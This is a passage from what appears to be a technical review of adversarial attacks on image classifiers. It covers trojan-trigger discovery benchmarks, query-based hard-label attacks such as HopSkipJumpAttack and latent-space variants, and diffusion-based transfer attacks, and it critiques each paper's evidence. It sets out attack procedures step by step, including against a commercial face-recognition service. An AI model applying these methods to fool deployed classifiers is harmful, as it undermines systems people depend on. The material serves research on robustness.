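Casper, Li and colleagues published the first large comparison with other tools in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. Four triggers were small pasted patches, such as a smiley; four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain; and four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada".

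They tested nine tools that generate or select images to reveal what a network responds to. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The 2021 attack did best on average among the seven existing methods. The leaders also included two new variants, SNAFUE and a version that retrains the generator to produce many patches instead of changing activations for one patch at a time. But people didn't find the trigger more than half the time with any of the tools, and no tool revealed the style trojans.

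Even so, 16 tools of another kind, which highlight the pixels that influenced an answer, did poorly on an easier task. They received images that already contained the trigger, yet most barely improved on a program that marks edges. Generating new features therefore has an advantage when nobody has a photograph containing the trigger.

The benchmark and the 2021 method have the same lead author, so independent tests would be useful. The benchmark may also be too easy. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so accidental faults could be harder to find.

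*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest that opened the same benchmark to outside teams a year later. Until then, people using the best single tool had found 49% of the triggers. An entry called RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. It builds directly on the 2021 attack, retraining BigGAN to draw patches that fool the victim classifier without resembling the target class.

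The contest also included four secret trojans, triggered by spoons, carrots, chairs and potted plants. RFLA-Gen2 identified all four. So did TextCAVs, which generates no images and instead measures how strongly the network responds to concepts given as words. SNAFUE identified only the spoon. The patch approach is therefore competitive, but not the only way to find such triggers. Style trojans remained difficult for every entry.

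Both winning methods also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. The comparison removes associations that any ImageNet classifier would have and leaves the planted ones. Developers looking for accidental faults usually have no clean copy, so these results probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

The 2024 contest appears to be the latest direct test of the approach. Newer tools have the same goal but use other methods. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises text prompts for a diffusion model to reveal a classifier's biases and describe them in words. *UNBOX* (2026) looks for misleading cues, such as backgrounds, without access to the classifier's activations or training data. In some of its tests, a low score can mean either that the tool described the class badly or that the classifier relies on the wrong feature. Planted faults avoid this ambiguity because the researchers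 know the right answer in advance.

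## Attacks that see only the victim's top answer

Most of the attacks so far follow the victim's gradient, which an attacker with hard-label access doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues' random search worked without it but needed about 800,000 queries for one small image of a digit, because a failed guess gave no information about where to search next. Newer attacks query the victim near its decision boundary, where every answer gives some information about which direction to search. A short latent code has fewer directions to distinguish, so searching it should take fewer queries.

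### Estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, developed a search on pixels that others later moved into latent codes. The attacker needs the original photograph and a second image to which the victim already gives the wanted wrong answer, such as a photograph of the target class. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Search the straight line between the two images, halving the interval each time, for the point where the victim's answer changes. This point lies on the decision boundary.
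2. Add small random patterns, called probes, to the boundary image, one at a time. Record +1 if the victim gives the wanted answer and −1 if it doesn't.
3. Multiply each probe by its +1 or −1 and average the results.
4. Move the image in the direction of this average, halving the step until the victim gives the wanted answer. Then return to step 1.

The probes are informative only near the boundary. Deep inside a class, every small probe gets the same answer, so the average is noise. At the boundary, about half the probes fall on each side. Those marked −1 tend to point away from the wanted answer, so reversing them makes them tend to point toward it, as those marked +1 already do. Averaging all the probes then preserves this shared direction, while their other components mostly cancel.

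Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the direction of the expected average approaches that of the victim's gradient as the probe size shrinks to zero. Their theorem doesn't give the error for a limited number of probes, but a short calculation does.

Let d be the number of dimensions searched and N the number of probes. Let n be the true direction, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and let each probe uᵢ consist of d independent numbers from a standard bell curve. If the boundary is flat at the scale of the probes, the victim's answer is the sign of n · uᵢ, and the estimate is

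e = (1/N) · Σ sign(n · uᵢ) · uᵢ

Along n, each probe contributes |n · uᵢ|, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. Along each of the other d − 1 directions, the contributions average zero with a variance of 1, so after N probes the leftover error has a variance of 1/N. Adding up these errors gives a squared length of about d/N. The total squared length of e is then about 0.64 + d/N, and the cosine of the angle between e and the true direction is

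alignment ≈ 0.80 / √(0.64 + d/N)

An alignment of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the estimate is at right angles to the true direction.

| Space searched | Dimensions | Alignment, 100 probes | Alignment, 1,000 probes | Probes for an alignment of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN's w | 512 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 270 |
| 28×28 colour patterns, enlarged | 2,352 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 1,200 |
| StyleGAN's W+ | 9,216 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 4,800 |
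| Pixels at 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 79,000 |
| Pixels at 1024×1024 | 3,145,728 | 0.0045 | 0.014 | 1.6 million |

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) derives a closely related formula for orthogonal probes and gives an alignment of about 0.02 for 100 probes at 224×224, which agrees with the table.

HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100 probes in its first round and 100√t in round t. A budget of 20,000 queries covers roughly 40 rounds, and the last uses about 650 probes, so even the 1,000-probe column assumes more probes than the attack uses in any round. The attack works despite poor estimates because it makes many small corrections, and a direction only slightly better than random still brings the image closer to the original.

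### What a smaller space gives up

The table gives alignments with the best direction inside the space searched, which may be poorly aligned with the victim's full pixel gradient. If the gradient's projection onto that space has a fraction ρ of the gradient's length, the alignment with the full gradient is ρ times the value in the table. Li and colleagues point out in QEBA that ρ is about √(k/n) for a random subspace of k dimensions among n pixel values. For such a subspace, when N is much smaller than k, k cancels out and the alignment is 0.80 · √(N/n), the same as in pixel space.

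The √(n/k) estimate of the smallest latent attack leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the generator's patterns point in random directions and all change the image equally fast. Crossing a flat boundary along an imperfect direction takes a step 1/alignment times as long as along the best one. With 1,000 probes at 1024×1024, a pixel attack then has to change the image about 70 times as much as the ideal pixel attack. For W+, the factor is about 73, which is 18.5 for the restricted space divided by an alignment of 0.254. For w, it is about 105. Under these assumptions, the attacker finds the best latent direction much more quickly but has to move much further along it, so the latent attack changes the image somewhat more than the pixel attack does.

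A latent attack can therefore save queries in this sense only if the generator's patterns are more effective against the victim than random ones. It can also have an advantage if people mind a large change to a face less than a small amount of static. Both conditions are plausible for faces.

An attacker can choose a good small space without a generator. QEBA draws its probes as coarse patterns and enlarges them to full size, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The gradient's projection onto a space with one sixteenth of the dimensions had half the gradient's full length. By the formula, this doubles the alignment for 100 probes to about 0.04. Li and colleagues give a higher figure of about 0.06.

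*Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) examines how coarse the patterns should be. Finer patterns capture more of the gradient but make it harder to estimate, and Zhang and colleagues prove that an intermediate scale is best. In their experiments, the best scale was 28×28 on all four datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and 56×56 for a commercial face-comparison service. At 28×28, the space has 2,352 dimensions, a quarter as many as W+.

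They also trained a GAN to generate the probes. This GAN learned to imitate other classifiers' gradients rather than photographs, so the attack still adds a pixel pattern. The table shows how often each of three kinds of probe brought the attacked image within a set distance of the original in 2,000 queries to ResNet-18 classifiers.

| Probes | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels (HopSkipJumpAttack) | 20% | 24% |
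| Enlarged coarse patterns (QEBA) | 80% | 54% |
| Patterns from a GAN | 90% | 54% |

Most of the benefit came from using coarse patterns, and on ImageNet the GAN added nothing. Beating HopSkipJumpAttack is therefore not evidence that a latent attack needs a generator of realistic images. QEBA would be a stronger baseline.

*Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used autoencoders and GANs in the same way. On CelebA, its GAN version needed only a few hundred queries to get as close to the original image as HopSkipJumpAttack did with more than 10,000. On datasets with more complicated gradients, it improved quickly but then got stuck far from the original. Li, Li and colleagues suspect unstable GAN training. Another possible reason is that the useful directions inside the GAN's range run out, and further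 queries can't find the ones outside it.

### Latent-HSJA: moving between two encoded faces

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, ran HopSkipJumpAttack in the W+ space of StyleGAN2 and called the method Latent-HSJA. The attacker chooses a source photograph of the person whom people should see in the finished image, and a target photograph of someone whom the victim already assigns to the wanted class.

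1. Encode both photographs into W+ with Richardson and colleagues' encoder. This gives the codes w_src and w_trg, each with 9,216 numbers.
2. Start from w_trg, whose image gets the wanted answer.
3. Move in a straight line toward w_src until the victim's answer is about to change.
4. Add random probes to the code, generate a face from each result, and submit the faces to the victim. Estimate a direction from the answers and take a step.
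5. Move toward w_src again, and repeat.

If w_adv is the current code, G the generator and F the victim, the attack minimises

‖w_adv − w_src‖ subject to F(G(w_adv)) = the wanted class

The search keeps only codes that get the wanted answer, so its success rate is 100% by construction. The measure of success therefore has to be how closely the finished face resembles the source.

Moving between StyleGAN codes helps from the first step, because the code halfway between two others usually produces a single, plausible face with features of both. The image halfway between two photographs in pixel space is a double exposure, with one face showing through the other. The pixel attack uses thousands of queries to remove the second face, a step the latent attack never needs.

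Na and colleagues found that the choice of encoder affected whether the attack succeeded. Codes obtained by optimisation fitted the photographs too closely and could make it fail. Tov and colleagues similarly found that the W+ codes that reproduce a photograph best are often the hardest to edit.

The victims were two ResNet18 classifiers trained on CelebA-HQ. One sorted faces by gender with 98.6% accuracy, and the other recognised 307 people with 87.8% accuracy. Na and colleagues tested only images for which the victim assigned the same label to the photograph and its reconstruction, so they did not count inversion errors as successful attacks.

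They measured resemblance with LPIPS and with a similarity score from a face recogniser. On the gender model, the average similarity after 500 queries was 0.769 for the latent attack and 0.546 for the pixel attack. After 20,000 queries, the pixel attack had the higher average, 0.886 compared with 0.828. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the latent attack's similarity rose by 0.007 and the pixel attack's by 0.106.

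The identity model shows the same pattern:

| Queries | Similarity, latent (higher is better) | Similarity, pixel | LPIPS, latent (lower is better) | LPIPS, pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.665 | 0.538 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.719 | 0.569 | 0.119 | 0.287 |
| 3,000 | 0.779 | 0.663 | 0.072 | 0.187 |
| 5,000 | 0.797 | 0.728 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 20,000 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

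The pixel attack overtakes the latent attack on similarity somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, but on LPIPS only after 10,000. Na and colleagues suggest starting with a latent search and then switching to a pixel search, but they did not test this combination.

### The missing inversion error

These figures make the latent attack look better than it is. Na and colleagues compared the pixel attack's finished image with the source photograph, but they compared the latent attack's with G(w_src), the encoder's reconstruction of that photograph. The latent attack's scores therefore leave out everything the reconstruction had already lost.

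That loss can be large. On celebrity photographs, Richardson and colleagues' encoder produced reconstructions with an average LPIPS of 0.17 and an identity similarity of 0.56. The pixel attack reached an LPIPS of 0.18 or 0.19 within 3,000 queries and about 0.13 within 5,000. If these measurements are comparable and both attacks are judged against the real photograph, the pixel attack would overtake the latent attack at around 3,000 queries, even if the latent attack added no error of its own. An attacker who needs a picture of a particular person, rather than just a convincing face, has to meet this harder standard of closeness to the real photograph.

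Similarity is measured against the reconstruction, so it would be 1 if w_adv reached w_src, however bad the inversion. Inversion error therefore can't explain why the scores level off near 0.82. Either the nearest misclassified faces in W+ are that different from the source, or the search stops finding nearer ones. Even with 650 probes, the alignment in W+ is only about 0.21, so an imperfect search remains a possible cause.

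The attack also minimises distance between codes, which is an uneven measure of how much the images differ. Na and colleagues noticed that a finished face was sometimes unacceptable even when its code was close to w_src. This fits Wang and Ponce's finding that equal steps in different latent directions change the image by very different amounts. Weighting each direction by how much it changes the image might help, but Na and colleagues weighted all 9,216 numbers in the code equally after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1.

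They report no human labels for the finished faces. When an attack on the gender task changes the victim's classification, the face may have gained some features of the other gender, as in Poursaeed and colleagues' pictures. Neither LPIPS nor a face recogniser can show whether people would still give the original answer.

### A commercial service and a missing photograph

Na and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, which distinguishes more than 10,000 people, with the company's permission. With about 20,000 queries per image, the finished faces had an average similarity of 0.694 and an LPIPS of 0.125. At Clarifai's price of $0.001 per query, each attack cost about $20. The test showed that the attack can work on a real service, but it covered only five pairs of photographs, too few to give a good estimate of how often the attack succeeds.

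An attacker who has no photograph that gets the wanted answer can generate random faces until one does. Using a StyleGAN trained on a separate collection of faces, Na and colleagues found faces for 183 of the 307 identities in 1,000 queries and for 305 in 80,000. The classifier made this easier because it had to assign every face to one of its 307 people, however poor the match. Only 36 identities had a face with more than 90% confidence after 1,000 queries, and 200 did after 80,000. A service that can answer "no match" would make this first step harder.

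### Latent Geometric Chords

Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), an attack by Khine and colleagues, adds the difference between two decoded images to the photograph, giving x′ = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀). The name refers to the difference G(z) − G(z₀), which joins two points on the image manifold as a chord, a straight line, joins two points on a curve.

LGC estimates directions with random probes, as Latent-HSJA does, but starts with 30 per round instead of 100. It then searches along a semicircle instead of a straight line. The semicircle runs from the current boundary code to z₀, in the plane that contains the line between them and the estimated direction. No point on it is further from z₀ than the current code is, so the attacker can look for a new boundary point anywhere along it, halving the arc each time.

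A targeted attack must start its search from an image that the victim already classifies as the target class. Encoding a photograph of that class isn't enough, because the formula would add x₀ − G(z₀), the details of x₀ that the autoencoder lost, to the decoded photograph. Khine and colleagues therefore subtract these details from the photograph before encoding it, so that they cancel when the formula adds them back.

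If the resulting image still doesn't get the label the attack needs, they adjust its code for up to 50 steps to lower a cross-entropy loss. They don't name the classifier that supplies this loss. If it is the victim, the adjustment uses gradients that a hard-label attacker doesn't have, so the targeted results partly depend on more access than the attack is claimed to need. A substitute classifier would avoid this problem but might not always produce a valid starting image.

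### The claim of 2k dimensions

Khine and colleagues say LGC is efficient partly because it searches a space of at most 2k dimensions, where k is the length of each code. Their theorem lets both codes vary, but an attack on one photograph fixes z₀.

A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, so k is 1. The differences between all pairs of points on it fill a disc, which has two dimensions. But if one of the two points stays fixed, the differences form only a shifted copy of the circle, which has one dimension. Even with both points free, the differences can have fewer than 2k dimensions, as with a straight line, where they form another line.

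The probes lead to the same answer. They change only z, and x₀ and G(z₀) are constants, so the derivative of x′ with respect to z is the generator's Jacobian. Adding the difference to the photograph gives the attacker no new direction at the current code. Varying both codes might allow a smaller change, but the attacker would have to estimate 2k numbers, and the alignment formula implies that each round would need about twice as many probes for the same accuracy.

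Khine and colleagues' comparison fits the more likely explanation, that LGC does better because it removes the inversion error. When they used G(z) as the finished image, it was blurred, with distorted colours and missing detail. They show this in pictures but don't report how the change affects the number of queries, so the comparison provides no evidence for the dimension claim.

### Results by query budget

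Khine and colleagues tested LGC on 200 images or pairs of images per classifier, all at 224×224. The table gives averages for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Each entry for pixel attacks is the best score among four attacks, including HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA, the source of LGC's semicircular search.

| Attack and query budget | SSIM, LGC (higher is better) | SSIM, best pixel attack | LPIPS, LGC (lower is better) | LPIPS, best pixel attack |
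|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, 1,000 | 0.977 | 0.682 | 0.049 | 0.342 |
| Any wrong answer, 2,500 | 0.993 | 0.757 | 0.023 | 0.241 |
| Any wrong answer, 5,000 | 0.996 | 0.860 | 0.017 | 0.143 |
| Any wrong answer, 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.940 | 0.015 | 0.069 |
| Chosen wrong answer, 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.506 | 0.358 | 0.525 |
| Chosen wrong answer, 2,500 | 0.819 | 0.539 | 0.242 | 0.499 |
| Chosen wrong answer, 5,000 | 0.906 | 0.581 | 0.144 | 0.424 |
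| Chosen wrong answer, 10,000 | 0.960 | 0.726 | 0.075 | 0.290 |

LGC leads throughout, and by a wide margin at small query budgets. In targeted attacks on ResNet50, its average straight-line distance after 10,000 queries was 12.8, while the best pixel attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, reached 21.6, or 1.7 times as much. The paper's headline claim that LGC needs a change only a sixth as large comes from comparing it with a weak baseline, CGBA, which reached 77.9.

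In straight-line distance, the pixel attack CGBA overtook LGC as the number of queries grew. On the vision transformer, with any wrong answer allowed, LGC's average distance after 1,000 queries was 11.0, compared with 13.2 for CGBA. The two were about equal after 2,500 queries, and after 10,000 LGC was at 3.1 and CGBA at 1.7. The pixel attack could choose from more possible changes, and with enough queries it found smaller ones. LGC's images still scored slightly better on SSIM and LPIPS, because those measures penalise fine static more than smooth patterns of the same size, and a decoder mostly produces smooth patterns.

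Khine and colleagues also restricted CGBA's search, running it on low-frequency patterns with a reduction factor of 4. If the factor applies to each side of the image, as in QEBA, CGBA searched 9,408 dimensions, about as many as W+ has, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain the results.

A distance of 3.1 at 224×224 corresponds to a typical change of 2 levels out of 255 per pixel value, which is smaller than many PGD experiments allow. LGC changes a latent code, but a change this small probably doesn't alter the image's content in any way a person could describe. Khine and colleagues call the changes semantic but also say the images are indistinguishable from the originals. The small distance fits the second description better, although they didn't test it on people. LGC's small-change results are therefore closer to those of an attack that adds well-shaped noise than to Latent-HSJA's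 edited faces.

Khine and colleagues also built a variant, LGC-H, for targeted attacks, where they expected the boundary to curve sharply and the semicircular search to waste queries. But after 10,000 queries, ordinary LGC had higher SSIM than LGC-H in targeted attacks on all six ImageNet and Places365 classifiers. The semicircular search evidently works better on these boundaries than they had expected.

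### Other datasets

The same autoencoder, trained only on ImageNet, also worked on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet50 trained on these scenes, LGC reached an SSIM of 0.980 in 1,000 queries, compared with 0.785 for the best pixel attack. In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the scores were 0.970 and 0.680. Removing the inversion error helps here too, because the original photograph supplies the detail and the autoencoder doesn't have to reproduce the scene well. A StyleGAN trained on faces could not produce a usable picture of a beach or an attic for Latent-HSJA to start from.

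Faces are a harder test of transfer. Khine and colleagues compared LGC with Latent-HSJA in attacks on ResNet-18 models for identity and gender. They report similarities above 0.99 for LGC in 3,000 queries and about 0.8 for Latent-HSJA, and conclude that LGC overcomes the reconstruction errors that limited Latent-HSJA. This comparison has two problems.

The Latent-HSJA scores are the same as those in the 2022 paper, which measured similarity with a face recogniser. Khine and colleagues describe their own score as structural similarity. If that is what they measured, the two columns contain different quantities. The 2022 scores also excluded reconstruction error, so removing that error can't explain an improvement over them.

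LPIPS allows a somewhat better comparison. After 1,000 queries, LGC was ahead of Latent-HSJA on identity (0.073 to 0.119) but behind on gender (0.111 to 0.052). By 3,000 queries it led on both. LGC's scores are measured against the real photograph and Latent-HSJA's against its reconstruction, so LGC's true lead is probably larger. A proper test would run both attacks on the same victims and photographs.

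### Victims trained against pixel attacks

Khine and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer that its developers had adversarially trained. After 10,000 queries, LGC's targeted images had an average SSIM of 0.941 and an LPIPS of 0.094, compared with 0.763 and 0.331 for the best pixel attack. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts as success, the SSIM was 0.996, compared with 0.969.

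The average distances suggest that adversarial training protects much better against pixel attacks than against LGC. With any wrong answer allowed, CGBA's average distance after 10,000 queries was 1.7 on the ordinary transformer and 3.4 on the adversarially trained one. LGC's average hardly changed, from 3.1 to 3.3. This could be evidence that adversarial training on pixel changes doesn't cover changes along an image manifold, as in Lin and colleagues' results on On-Manifold ImageNet.

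The medians don't support that reading. CGBA's median distance was 1.40 on the ordinary transformer and 1.34 on the adversarially trained one, while LGC's fell from 2.88 to 1.66. For a typical image, the adversarially trained model was no harder for CGBA to fool and easier for LGC. A minority of resistant images must have raised the averages. The test used only correctly classified images. Adversarially trained classifiers often have lower clean accuracy, so many of the images they classify correctly may lie close to a boundary. Each model was also tested on a different random selection of images, which makes small differences unreliable. Testing both transformers on the same photographs would separate the effect of the training from the effect of image selection.

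## From GANs to the decoders of diffusion models

Since 2023, diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in these attacks. Many of the attacks use Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text descriptions. An attacker can use its two parts, an autoencoder and a denoising network, separately. The autoencoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and rebuilds the image from that grid. The denoising network starts from a grid of random noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the text. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels.

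### The Stable Diffusion autoencoder

The encoder turns a 512×512 colour image into a 64×64 grid with four numbers per cell, or 16,384 numbers in all. Each cell corresponds to a block of 8×8 pixels, and changing its numbers mainly alters that part of the picture. StyleGAN's w has no such layout, because every style applies to a whole feature map. The autoencoder also constrains the image much less, with 48 image values per code number, compared with 341 for W+ and 6,144 for w.

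The grid is the main reason the autoencoder can handle almost any photograph. StyleGAN's code describes how a whole face or bedroom fits together, whereas each cell of the grid only has to record what a small block of the image looks like. Edges, fur and brickwork appear in many kinds of scene. The developers also trained the autoencoder on a large, varied collection of images. Encoding a photograph takes one pass through a network, with no search for a code.

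The reconstruction isn't exact, though. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encoded and decoded photographs at 256×256 and got a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error where higher is better) of 25.98 decibels. This is a typical error of 5% of the pixel range, or 13 levels out of 255. StyleGAN2's optimisation method had an error of about 7% on celebrity faces, so the autoencoder improves more on range and speed than on accuracy.

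The loss has little effect on classification accuracy. In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) inverted photographs through the whole of Stable Diffusion and reconstructed them. Ten classifiers mislabeled an average of 7.4% of the reconstructions, compared with 6.8% of the original photographs.

### Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Magic* (2023) had already attacked classifiers through this autoencoder without the denoising network. Shaar and colleagues turned the idea into a transfer attack, which never queries the victim. The attacker optimises an image against a surrogate, a classifier that they can run themselves, and relies on the result fooling other classifiers as well. It works like this:

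1. Encode the photograph x at 256×256 pixels. This gives a code z₀ with 4,096 numbers.
2. Decode the current code z to get an image x′.
3. Make four random versions of x′, each resized to between 224 and 288 pixels with a random interpolation method and cropped near the centre.
4. Run the surrogate on all four, compute the loss and adjust z with Adam.
5. At every tenth step, blur the difference z − z₀ slightly across neighbouring cells.
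6. Stop after 150 steps.

The loss is

L(z) = −C(z) + 10 · P(z)

P(z) = (1/n) · Σ max(|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0)

C is the surrogate's cross-entropy for the correct class, averaged over the four versions. P is the average amount by which the n pixel values exceed the limit ε, which is 16 levels out of 255. The versions are random because the decoder's output must be shrunk to the 224×224 images that most classifiers take, and a change that works under one way of shrinking may fail under another.

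PGD enforces its limit by clipping pixels. This attack can't do the same, because clipping x′ and encoding it again would not preserve the changes to the code, and no simple limit on z corresponds to a limit on pixels. Shaar and colleagues therefore only penalise violations, and the penalty is weak. If every pixel value exceeded the limit by 10 levels, the loss would rise by 10 × 10/255, or 0.39, whereas the attack gains 6.9 when the surrogate's confidence in the correct class falls from 100% to 0.1%.

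The finished images exceed the limit. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their average PSNR was 22.26, which corresponds to a typical change of 20 levels, while an image that stays within 16 levels everywhere has a PSNR of at least 24.05. The success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as ε varied from 4 to 32 levels, so the attack is unrestricted in practice.

Part of that change is reconstruction error. If this error is unrelated to the change made by the attack, the squares of the two add, and the attack alone would produce a change of about 15 levels, compared with 20 in total. Shaar and colleagues could have cancelled the reconstruction error, as Latent Geometric Chords does.

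### Success on unseen classifiers

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and nine classifiers, five convolutional and four transformers. Three of the convolutional classifiers also served in turn as the surrogate. The table shows results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The published averages include the surrogate, so the success rates here are recalculated without it. P2FA, BFA and GI-FGSM are pixel attacks. DiffAttack changes the latents of a diffusion model while keeping the image close to the original.

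| Attack | Success on four other convolutional classifiers | Success on four transformers | LPIPS (lower is better) | People who judged the image original | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 0.232 | 11.5% | 22.7 |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 0.271 | not tested | 2.2 |
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% | 0.323 | 19.2% | 0.5 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 0.124 | 57.0% | 68.4 |
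| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 0.235 | 19.0% | 38.1 |

P2FA did slightly better on convolutional classifiers, but Latent Transfer Attack did about 14 points better on transformers. Shaar and colleagues think the decoder tends to produce smooth, broad changes, which affect features that both kinds of network share, while pixel attacks exploit features specific to the surrogate's architecture.

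The latent attack also changed the images more, by 20 levels compared with 11 to 14 for the pixel attacks. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its published average success rate was 98.4%, against 79.3% for the best baseline, but its typical change rose to 29 levels, at least twice that of any pixel attack. Shaar and colleagues attribute the high success rate to VGG-16's simple, generic features, but the size of the change probably helped too.

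The size of the change to the image explains less of the results on defended classifiers. Against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the latent attack succeeded 63.9% of the time and DiffAttack 35.5%, although DiffAttack changed its images nearly as much (17 levels).

In a small human test, eight people looked at one image at a time and said whether it was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of the latent attack's images, about the same share as for images with GI-FGSM's pixel noise. The test didn't include unattacked reconstructions, so some images may have looked modified because the autoencoder had blurred them. The participants were also not asked what the images showed, so we don't know whether the attacked images kept their class.

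### What the decoder contributes

Shaar and colleagues ran the attack with its parts switched on and off. These success rates include the surrogate.

| Version | Success | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 25.98 | 0.118 |
| Optimise the code | 96.8% | 19.87 | 0.369 |
| … with the pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 | 0.363 |
| … with random versions | 98.1% | 19.31 | 0.387 |
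| … with smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 | 0.204 |
| … with random versions and smoothing | 90.3% | 22.06 | 0.237 |
| Full attack | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.235 |

Without smoothing, the latent attack has a worse LPIPS score and a larger pixel error than every pixel attack in the comparison. Passing an image through the decoder therefore doesn't make it look natural. The autoencoder has to reproduce gravel, fur and film grain, so its decoder can also produce much of what people would call noise.

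A deeper reason is that Stable Diffusion's decoder has learned how to draw each block of an image, while its denoising network has learned which blocks belong together. Almost any random z gives a face in a StyleGAN trained on faces, because the generator itself has learned what faces look like, but a random grid fed to the Stable Diffusion decoder gives a meaningless texture. An attack that uses the decoder alone therefore discards most of what the model has learned about how pictures look.

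Smoothing replaces a little of that knowledge with the simple rule that neighbouring cells should change in similar ways. Strengthening the blur steadily improved the images but cut the success rate from 97.8% to 82.3%, so the attack relied partly on the fine detail that the blur removed. The random versions add only 1.3 points to the basic attack but 8.3 points when smoothing is on. They seem to matter most when the attack can no longer rely on fine detail.

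Shaar and colleagues also found that most of the energy in the attack's changes is at low frequencies, a much larger share than in the pixel attacks' changes. But they measured this on the full attack, so the smoothing may account for part of it. The missing control is a pixel attack with the same 150 Adam steps, the same random versions and a similar blur applied to the change. If it transferred to transformers as well as the full attack does, the decoder would explain little of the transfer.

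### Steering the whole diffusion process

An attacker can again make use of what the denoising network has learned by changing the grid while it is still noisy. The remaining denoising steps then redraw the picture around the change and tend to remove anything implausible. This requires many passes through a large network.

Chen, Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with Adversarial Content Attack (ACA). A captioning model first describes the photograph. The attacker then runs the denoising backwards for 50 steps to find a noisy grid from which Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph. Small errors build up, so the attacker tunes the model's "empty prompt" at each step to correct them. Finally, the attacker shifts the noisy grid along the surrogate's gradient for ten rounds.

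ACA fooled the other classifiers 54% to 59% of the time, depending on the surrogate, while eight earlier attacks on shape, texture or colour reached at most 42%. It took 125 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, about half of it for the inversion, compared with 19 seconds for the slowest earlier attack.

ACA's images scored higher than the original photographs on five automatic quality measures. These measure how pleasing a picture is but don't check whether it still shows the same thing, and Chen, Li and colleagues concede that the main subject sometimes changed. ACA was also among the diffusion attacks that failed *SCOOTER*'s test with people.

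Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, start from random noise instead of a photograph. They want to imitate natural errors, in which a classifier relies on a misleading cue, such as water for a shark. Their attack therefore deliberately adds features of the wrong class. At each of 200 denoising steps, it replaces the network's estimate of the noise with

e′ = e + (1 − μ) · ω · v₁ + μ · ρ · v₂ − s · β · g

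Here e is the noise estimate without a prompt, v₁ is the change in that estimate when the prompt names the true class, such as "burger", and v₂ is the change when it names both classes, such as "banana and burger". The weight μ, set to 0.2, moves the picture toward the mixture. The gradient g, scaled to length 1, raises the surrogate's confidence in "banana". β is the noise level at that step, and ω, ρ and s set the strength of each part.

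The surrogate can't classify a noisy latent grid, so the attack gives it a decoded estimate of the finished picture. The attack averages the surrogate's output over several transformed copies of this estimate, which reduces its tendency to add invisible noise. It also repeats some steps by adding noise back and removing it again, so that the diffusion network can repair damage to the picture. If any wrong class will do, the attack targets the one whose name is closest in meaning to the true class.

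With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this untargeted version had an average success rate of 68.2% over nine classifiers, compared with 52.9% for ACA and 47.2% for DiffAttack. Each image took 103 seconds on a consumer GPU.

These rates are hard to interpret because a picture with both a burger and a banana has two defensible labels, and Stable Diffusion can draw the requested class badly. A simpler attack in the same comparison uses only the surrogate's gradient and mostly makes changes too small to notice, yet it fooled each of the other classifiers 26% to 35% of the time. Such similar rates across very different networks may come partly from badly drawn images. The comparison gives the classifiers' error on clean photographs (5.7%) but not on unattacked Stable Diffusion images, which would be the right baseline.

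Damaged images can also raise the success rate. When the surrogate was ViT-H, a large transformer, and the target class was random, average success reached 73.2%, the highest in the study. Collins and colleagues attribute this partly to visible artefacts.

Steering the whole process also takes a lot of memory, because a program normally stores every intermediate state to compute a gradient through many denoising steps. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs two linked copies of the grid, arranged so that each step has an exact inverse. The program can then recompute earlier states instead of storing them, which cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes without lowering the success rate.

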